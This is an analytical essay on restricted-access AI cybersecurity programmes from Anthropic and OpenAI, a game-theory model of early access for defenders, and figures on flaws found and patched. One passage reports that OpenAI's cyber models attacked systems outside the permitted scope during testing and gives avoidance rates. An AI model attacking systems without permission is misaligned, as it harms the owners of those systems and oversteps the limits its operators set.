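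In those scenarios, nothing automatically blocked a Red Team member from carrying out a successful attack, so Anthropic relied on its vetting and monitoring. The test doesn't measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work. Anthropic warns members in every tier that this will sometimes happen.

Two days after the merger, Anthropic launched a programme for people who protect *operational technology*, the equipment that controls machinery in places such as power stations and waterworks. The programme provides models, threat research and on-site engineers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the announcement that Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

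### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Users who verified their identity would get fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, notes that verification involved a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

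On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said it would extend its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate and apply to both small and large defenders. It also argued that the risk depends on who uses a model and for what, as well as on the model itself.

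This argument was easier for OpenAI to make because it held back only a more permissive version of GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic was withholding its most capable model altogether. Anyone could already use the standard GPT-5.4, which OpenAI believed had good enough safeguards for general access. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a few hundred users, drawn from vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity*. An identity check can't reveal what someone intends to do, but it does make a member who misuses the model easier to trace.

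OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government bodies that test AI models so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. In its announcements, OpenAI said it wanted participants to share what they discovered, but presented this more as a hope than a condition.

In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into a test service. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. OpenAI released the full version in June,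 according to its *Daybreak* (2026).

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that a screening system outside the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the outside screening from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained to refuse less, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

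OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue therefore allows almost none of this work, but OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, who mainly need help with tasks such as reviewing code and checking patches.

Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in September but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Daybreak Blue did not remove this restriction. Astra refused every task under Blue on a test called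 RemoteExploitBench, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic had faced much the same problem with Mythos Preview and kept the whole model back, whereas OpenAI released Astra and had it refuse restricted cyber tasks.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, completed 95% of the same tasks. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers received it. OpenAI said it would extend access to all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It gave all of them access to the older GPT-5.6-Cyber immediately.

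A vetted customer can still cause accidental harm if the model attacks systems without permission. OpenAI's models did this during the summer, so the company included a simulation of one such incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When it was also given a deployment prompt, it avoided them every time.

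OpenAI added account security requirements, monitoring for rule-breaking and more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. The security company Dragos tried OpenAI's cyber models in a mock power plant, and OpenAI adjusted the safeguards afterwards.

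### The programmes compared

| | Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Cyber Verification Program (merged form, since October) | Trusted Access for Cyber (from February) | Daybreak Blue and Red (since August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | About 200 organisations with critical software | Organisations that do security work; individuals for the lowest tier only | Verified individuals and teams; fewer for the Cyber models | Approved individuals and organisations; selected Red customers first for GPT-6 Cyber |
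| **Who decides** | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI, partly by automated identity checks | OpenAI |
| **What members get** | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with fewer blocks in higher tiers | Fewer refusals; for some, GPT-5.4-Cyber or GPT-5.5-Cyber | Blue: general models without outside screening; Red: models trained for cyber work |
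| **What the company monitors** | Not stated in its announcements | Stored user data, with some exemptions | Signs of misuse; it may limit use that leaves no stored data | Misuse, and models that break rules |
| **What the company publishes** | Launch partners, lessons and some repairs | Entry rules and totals of flaws found | Some participants and examples of what each level allows | Some partners, test results and selected flaws |

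By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking applications, checking identities and reserving their least restricted tools for a smaller group. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic's published criteria are more specific, listing the certificates and registrations that count as evidence. OpenAI says it prefers objective criteria, but its announcements describe its vetting only in general terms. Anthropic still keeps much discretion, since matching a description in its rules doesn't guarantee approval.

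Besides the obstacle of vetting, small defenders face the problem that searching large amounts of code with these models can be expensive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can register their interest.

Some defenders will benefit without joining either programme. OpenAI invites security companies to build its cyber models into their products. Anthropic lets an approved firm use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided the firm's staff review the results and the customer never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. A hospital with no security staff could have such a firm examine its records software, if it can pay for the service.

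## When does early access help defenders in theory?

To work out when a head start like this is worth having, Landolt and colleagues built a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first, choosing how long to keep a new model from the attacker. The defender and the attacker then race to repair or exploit the same few flaws. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it.

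### The race

The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out an exploit.

Shipping always succeeds. Every other step succeeds with a fixed probability per round, which depends on the AI model the player is using. After a failure, the player can try again in the next round.

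An attack does less damage as users install the patch. If *d* is the damage an attack does when no system has the patch, then

damage in a round = *d* × (1 − *coverage*)

Coverage is the share of systems with the patch. It is zero until the defender ships, and after that

coverage = min(1, *ρ* × rounds since shipping)

A fixed share *ρ* of all systems installs the patch each round until every system has it, and a better AI model does not raise *ρ*.

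The company has three options. It can release the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender immediately and to the attacker *W* rounds later, or withhold it from both for the whole game. Landolt and colleagues assume that the company cares about the defender's losses but also pays for every round of delay:

company's payoff = defender's welfare − cost of delay per round × rounds withheld from the attacker

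The defender's welfare is minus the sum of the expected damage and a small penalty for each action the defender takes. For every possible *W*, the paper solves the race backwards from the last round, assuming both sides play as well as they can. The company then picks the option with the highest payoff.

### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the game, not to solve it. A step with success probability *p* takes 1/*p* rounds on average. Suppose *p* is 0.5 with the new AI model and 0.2 with the old one, and 25% of systems install a patch in each round after it ships. For simplicity, suppose also that each step takes exactly the average number of rounds and that the attacker doesn't study the patch.

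If both sides have the new model, the defender spends two rounds finding the flaw, two writing the patch, two testing it and one shipping it, for a total of 7 rounds. The attacker is ready after 4. Let *d* be 1, and let the attacker strike at the end of round 4 and of every later round. The first four attacks do full damage, and the next three do 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as users install the patch, so the total damage is 5.5.

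If only the defender has the new model, the attacker needs five rounds to find the flaw and five to write the exploit. By round 10 the patch has been out for three rounds and 75% of systems have it. The attacker's first strike does 0.25 units of damage, and a round later no vulnerable systems remain.

| Who has the new model | Patch ships after | Attacker is ready after | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
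| Nobody | 16 rounds | 10 rounds | 8.5 |
| Both sides | 7 rounds | 4 rounds | 5.5 |
| Only the defender | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 0.25 |

In this example, giving both sides a better model helps a little, and giving it only to the defender helps far more. But whether public release does better than withholding the model from everyone depends on the number of rounds counted. Over the first 10 rounds, withholding leads to 1 unit of damage and public release to 5.5, because a shared upgrade brings forward the attacks as well as the repairs.

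### Why the gap matters more than the shared level

Landolt and colleagues ran their game with estimated success rates for five AI models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides shared the same model, moving from the oldest to the newest raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides have better tools but the defender is hardly better off. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

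They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. Faster steps also let the attacker start sooner, while users install patches no faster than before. But their estimated success rates suggest another cause. The table below applies the 1/*p* rule to those rates for a single flaw, again ignoring attacks that start from a patch.

| Model both sides use | Average rounds until the patch ships | Average rounds until the attacker is ready |
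|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

With GPT-4o, the defender finishes before the attacker on average despite the extra steps, but with Mythos Preview, the defender finishes three rounds after the attacker. Between those two models, the estimated chance of writing an exploit in a given round rose more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rose less than fourfold, from 0.09 to 0.31. The defender's longer path is therefore only part of the problem, and a model that improves attack faster than repair is especially risky to release to everyone at once. The 48-round limit also makes the oldest model look less harmful than it is, because some of the damage from such slow attackers would come after the game ends.

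Early access to Mythos Preview lets the defender finish first. The defender ships the patch after 10.2 rounds, and an attacker who still uses Opus 4.6 is ready after 11.7. At the installation rate Landolt and colleagues chose, only about a sixth of systems would have the patch by then, so early access reduces the damage in their game but leaves most of it.

Public release and withholding the model from everyone both leave attacker and defender equally capable. Withholding also has the highest delay cost for the company. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best option was an early-access window of 24 rounds (about 168 days). It improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with public release, at a delay cost of 1.2. Keeping the attacker on the old model permanently would have improved it by 3.75, so a longer window would have added little.

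The length of the early access window depends heavily on the cost of delay, for which there is no public data. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05 per round, which is within a range that produced windows of intermediate length in an earlier trial with invented success rates. For Mythos Preview, they found some early access worthwhile at every cost they tried, but they don't claim to know the right number of days.

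Delay may not hurt the company. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that restricted access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the provider, whether or not it improves security. A company with those incentives might restrict a model for longer than is good for the public, whereas Landolt and colleagues worry that the company will release it too soon.

### Where the numbers come from

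Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes one of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues used estimates from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts estimated each AI model's success rate at each step from benchmark results and the developers' documentation.

The method comes from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who are also two of the game's four authors. It imitates the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. They tested it by hiding the scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asking simulated panels to predict them from the remaining scores. Panels run on two leading models missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. That is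 a good result, but predicting a missing test score is a different task from converting test scores into weekly odds of success against real software.

To allow for uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues redrew the success rates 150 times for each step up from one AI model to the next, using the spread of opinion within the panel. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. These percentages probably overstate how secure the result is, because the panel's five personas all ran on one model, which leaves out disagreement between models. Lorenz and Fritz found that switching the underlying model moved first-round estimates by 4.8 points, while switching the persona moved them by 2.4. After discussion, the models still differed by 4.4 points, but the personas differed by only 0.5.

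Direct tests gave mixed results, whereas the panel had rated every AI model as better at writing patches than exploits. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the game, reports tests in which three AI systems attacked and repaired the same 209 known flaws. A system based on GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and one based on Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. Only the system based on GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 175 repaired and 161 exploited. On unpublished flaws, repair scored higher than attack in two software environments and lower in three.

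The comparison is imperfect because the AI models are different and the two tasks have different standards of success. In the same tests, there were 524 checks on defenders' work, some of it unfinished, and in 92 of them a different exploit succeeded after the original one had stopped working. The game leaves out this problem because every patch that ships in it works.

The installation rate is also too favourable. Landolt and colleagues took an industry figure of 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw and set *ρ* at 0.11, so that every system has the patch after nine weeks. But if systems install it at a steady rate over that period, the average system gets it after four and a half weeks, half the industry figure. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) suggests that this matters. In its model of the race after a flaw becomes public, installing patches five times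 faster made a large difference, while writing them instantly made little. Of the five AI success rates in the release game, patch testing and patch writing had the most influence on damage, but that comparison held the speed of installation fixed.

The game also simplifies what the two sides know and want. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw and can time repairs accordingly. Landolt and colleagues accept that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that early access would still be the best choice without this assumption. That is plausible, since a defender who can't see the attacker's progress would struggle under public release too, but they didn't solve that version of the game.

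They also treat the contest as *zero-sum*, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and spends nothing on the attack. This gives an upper limit on harm, because real attackers must spend money and effort. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) accounts for this spending. In its model, an attacker may not pursue an exploit if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair it soon after a break-in. If real attackers reason this way, early access could also deter some attacks.

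### If the attacker already has an equal model

In the release game, the attacker can get the new capability only from the company. Commey drops this assumption and lets attackers find a substitute, for example by stealing a model or using a foreign one. Early access then gives defenders a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, then

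chance of a head start = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Extending the window can't raise this chance above *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*). In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one does little better. In Commey's main scenario, where defenders are faster and attackers are slower, a 168-day window would succeed about 58% of the time. All these rates are illustrative.

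If the attacker already has an equal model, the chance is zero. In the toy example, the damage is then 5.5 whether or not the company releases its model to the public. Defenders still need the model, because with the old one their patch ships after 16 rounds and the damage rises to 14.5. Keeping everyone else out no longer holds this attacker back, so the remaining reason for restriction is to stop less capable criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model and would gain the most from a public release.

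### If the circle leaks

Landolt and colleagues assume that the model never leaks from the defenders who have it, and Commey also leaves out leaks from selected recipients. The toy example shows roughly what a leak would do. Suppose the attacker gets the new model after round 5, having just found the flaw with the old one. Building the exploit with the new model takes two rounds, so the attacker is ready after round 7, just as the patch ships. The damage is 2.5, ten times as much as without the leak but less than half as much as under public release.

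A leaked report of a flaw can do as much harm as a leaked model. If the attacker learns of the flaw in round 2, when the defender finds it, and writes the exploit with the old model, the attacker is again ready after round 7. A company that guards logins to its model but lets members share findings carelessly could lose as much of the lead.

Project Glasswing had roughly 50 members before its June expansion and roughly 200 after it. If each member had an independent 1% chance of leaking during the window, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, and the real risk depends on how well members protect their accounts.

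### If most defenders are outside the circle

The release game has only one defender, who always gets early access and whose patches reach every system. In practice, some software makers don't get early access, and during the early-access period they and the attackers both use older models. In the toy example, systems that depend on those makers suffer 8.5 units of damage, compared with 5.5 under public release. Systems whose makers have early access suffer 0.25. Early access therefore leads to less total damage than public release only if patches from the makers who have it cover more than about 36% of systems. At 20% coverage, the average damage is 6.85.

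This threshold depends on how much outsiders would gain from having the new model. In the calibrated game, a shared upgrade barely changes the defender's welfare, so outsiders would lose little by waiting, and early access for even a small group could be worthwhile. Commey expects outsiders to contribute more, because additional maintainers cover programs, languages and countries that a few selected firms would miss. Commey thinks a selected group can replace broad access only if it covers a similar range of systems and works at a similar speed.

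Early access looks less clearly superior in Commey's comparison with permanent restriction and two kinds of open-weight release, one with built-in safeguards and one with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% and early access in 31%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. In the main scenario, early access narrowly came out best.

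Early access doesn't protect an organisation that lacks the staff or money to act on what it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that a defender who invests enough can plausibly find every flaw in its own systems. The argument matters in practice only if organisations make that investment, and a hospital with an old network and no security team probably won't.

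Even well-funded members can find more flaws than they can repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repairs as a queue. If usable findings arrive faster than a team can handle them, the backlog grows, staff get worse at identifying urgent cases, and the risk of a break-in rises. This never happens in Landolt and colleagues' game because it has at most three flaws. Large technology firms in Glasswing seem to have avoided the problem so far, since *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that they disclosed more than twice as many flaws without becoming slower to fix them.

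## What has early access achieved, and how long does the lead last?

In 2026 some companies that own their code repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, but open-source maintainers received reports of flaws far faster than they could fix them. A rival developer claimed to have matched Claude Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits within about four months of the model's launch.

### From a candidate flaw to an installed patch

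On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model had a lower false alarm rate than human testers.

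These are the companies' own figures. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, and it planned to withhold details until users had widely installed the patches. It pointed to indirect signs of progress, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. It also said that, besides finding flaws, the model had helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

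Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes a count for most stages. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate flaws** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| **Confirmed by human reviewers** | 1,587 of 1,752 checked (only candidates the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 of 6,376 checked |
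| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge** | 97 | 629 |
| **Patch installed by users** | Not counted | Not counted |

The number of candidates first drops sharply at human review. By November, reviewers had checked only about one in six. For each candidate, they reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Even confirmed flaws may then wait to be reported. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, and in November it still had many confirmed flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

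Reviewers agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62%) of the 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The others were less severe or not real. If the partners' total of 10,000 relies on the model's own ratings, it may need to be reduced by a similar proportion.

Anthropic can avoid the wait by sending reports without review, but then the maintainers have to check them. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The November count was 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports after discovering that they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it withdrew. Some maintainers had therefore probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

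Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he had analysed 34 by early November, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment. Stenberg's experience shows how much work unreviewed reports can create. Other projects may find them more useful, because many people have already searched curl for flaws.

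OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project, launched in June with the security company Trail of Bits, in which security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. The project also helps with patches. Trail of Bits put its entire security research organisation on the effort and worked across 19 projects, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, which suggests that careful review at that scale would take much more skilled labour.

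The numbers drop sharply again at patching. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the 90-day deadline. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down.

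By November the deadline explained much less, because Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, about 60% would still have had no known patch. Removing duplicates would lower that share, but some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later, which would raise it.

Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. An average calculated so early can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out those that take longer.

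Anthropic counts how many flaws maintainers have patched, but not how many devices have received the patches. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, so a fake bank site would look genuine. Lohn and Jackson's model suggests that getting patches onto devices may be the step that matters most.

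### Repairs by companies that own the code

Mozilla is the clearest case of early access leading to repairs. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla's team found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were high-severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them when a user visited a malicious page. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

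The model's accuracy was part of the reason. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, open-source projects a few months earlier mostly knew AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop". Such reports took almost no effort to produce, but maintainers had to spend time checking each one. Mozilla also has its own engineers and controls its own releases, so it could fix a bug and release the update without waiting for anyone else.

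Other companies that fixed their own code were also fast, even without Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic released in spring 2026, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times the number of flaws reported by Anthropic that open-source maintainers were known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers. The customers' flaws may also have been easier to fix. Still, the comparison suggests that for many organisations the shortage of people to make repairs was a bigger obstacle than the lack of access to a restricted model.

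Anthropic later said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw, so this total isn't directly comparable with the others.

OpenAI's November figures for GPT-6 Cyber cover both kinds of software. The model found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and helped write the patches, and Mozilla has since fixed them all, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. Many independent developers maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model found 2,308 potential flaws in it, and OpenAI reproduced 1,726 of them, about three-quarters. For 948, the model helped develop exploits that could give someone with an ordinary account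 full control of the machine.

These are OpenAI's own numbers, and ITPro gives no count of Linux patches to compare them with. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, noted in his weekly update that a recent release contained "various AI fixes". He added that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". If he is right, the kernel's backlog is shrinking. But he was describing the whole kernel, so his remark doesn't show how many of OpenAI's findings developers had fixed.

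### Counts from outside the companies

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has kept his own count of Anthropic's findings since April, using public catalogues, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVE records that he could credit to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in the year to that date.

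The CVE count probably understates Anthropic's contribution, because some maintainers fix flaws without requesting a CVE number, and partners who find flaws in their own products may not mention the model they used. Even so, it usefully corrects the headline figures by showing that most flaws published worldwide in 2026 had no visible connection to Anthropic.

Garrity also counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, up 15 since September. Anthropic's own total was 629. One likely reason for the gap is that a finding can appear in the ledger weeks after it is patched, so the ledger can miss recent fixes. Anthropic's figure is probably more accurate, but outsiders can't verify all of it.

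Another change in the ledger was a rise in entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Under Anthropic's published definitions, a "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows poor sorting at Anthropic and is not evidence of how often outsiders rediscover flaws. Garrity, however, interprets it as evidence that other people were finding the same flaws and fixing them first. Findings that repeat an issue already known elsewhere can fall under a separate category, "withdrawn". There were 419 withdrawn entries, but Anthropic also withdraws findings for other reasons.

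Garrity's data on attacks are harder to interpret. He found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws, one of them a critical flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let anyone read its database. He takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but one would also expect few attacks if early access worked, because users would have patches before attackers knew of the flaws. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that became public without this head start.

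Google's threat intelligence group looked at flaws from all sources. Its October figures, which ITPro summarises, show that monthly disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year and that the number of flaws attackers exploited had risen similarly. The rise in disclosures could be good news, since defenders publish many of the flaws they fix, but the rise in exploitation is not. The figures show that the access programmes had not reversed the overall trend by October. They don't show that AI caused the increase or that the programmes made it worse, and exploitation might have risen faster without the programmes.

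In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security in June, Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but noted that developers had patched almost none of them, and thought there was "something fishy about the data". The shortage of reviewers and maintainers is a fairly ordinary explanation for the low number of patches. His complaint that Anthropic was asking for trust still applies to the partners' 10,000 flaws, which are not listed in any public ledger.

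### How long the lead lasts

When a competing AI company catches up, defenders lose their lead only if attackers can get the competitor's model to do what they want.

Mythos Preview seems to have been well ahead at turning flaws into attacks when it launched. In Anthropic's tests, it turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous flagship model produced two, as Schneier and Lie noted in Schneier on Security. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks.

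Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, at least by OpenAI's account. In May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop exploits. By August, four months after the Mythos launch, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes as competitive with Mythos Preview on the same test while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI's safeguards stopped nearly all requests for advanced attack techniques from ordinary users, so few attackers could use that ability directly. Defenders therefore kept some of their lead over most attackers.

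Open-weight models are a bigger threat to the lead, because an attacker can run one privately and remove its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between early August and early November. Anthropic forecast a later date, but it was predicting when many other companies would have such models, which could take longer than the first open-weight release.

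A gap measured on earlier models may not hold for the next one, and a test score doesn't show how well a model performs against real software. But even the slow end of the estimate leaves little time, given how slowly open-source flaws are repaired. Almost seven months after the launch, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

Some critics doubt that early access gave defenders much of a lead. The security company Aisle claims that small public models can find the flaws in Anthropic's examples. If so, attackers could already have found those flaws in April, and withholding Mythos Preview protected users less than Anthropic suggested.

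The main objection to Aisle's result is that its models were shown where to look. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Aisle's defenders reply that Anthropic's method also divides a program into parts and has the model examine each one. An attacker could do the same with a cheap model.

That reply is reasonable, but it makes false alarms much more important. Suppose a program has 10,000 parts, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model wrongly flags 5% of the sound parts. The attacker must check about 500 false alarms to find the real flaw. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% produces about ten. Schneier and Lie mention independent research on similar models in which systems that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent flaws in repaired code. Showing a small model only the faulty part doesn't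 measure how often it flags sound code.

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* describes a separate replication with stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using an open-source coding tool. The models reproduced published flaws in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD and in Botan, an encryption library. For wolfSSL and the video software FFmpeg, they found only part of the problem. Both models are closed, so the test provides little evidence of how far open-weight models lag. People who repeat a published search also have the advantage of knowing that there is something to find.

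Schneier went further in June, calling the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws "just not true". The replications give him some support, since other models could evidently find several of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement. But they don't show that those models could find as many flaws as Mythos with as few false alarms, or write exploits as well as it does. Writing exploits is where the difference in Anthropic's Firefox test was largest. Mythos's lead was therefore probably shorter for finding individual flaws than for turning them into attacks.

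### Whether different models find the same flaws

An attacker with a model as good as Mythos Preview won't necessarily find the flaws on Anthropic's list. The security company Echo had three AI models search three software projects, and the models had only one of 121 candidate flaws in common. Echo sells security products and its sample is small, but if the result holds more widely, it changes what defenders should expect from an embargo.

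Low overlap makes it safer to keep a particular flaw secret, because someone using a different model will probably miss it. But it also suggests that the software contains many more flaws than any one model has found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For flaws, the estimate is

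total flaws ≈ (flaws found by model A × flaws found by model B) / flaws found by both

Suppose two models each find 50 real flaws in a program. If 25 of those flaws are the same, the program probably contains about 100, and the two models together have found 75 of them. If only one is the same, the estimate rises to 2,500, and they have found 99. Fixing all 99 would barely reduce an attacker's choices.

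The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent, which is rarely true of software. Echo's result also covers candidate flaws, some of which may be false alarms. Two models may find many of the same real flaws but raise entirely different false alarms, so the overlap among real flaws could be much higher than one in 121.

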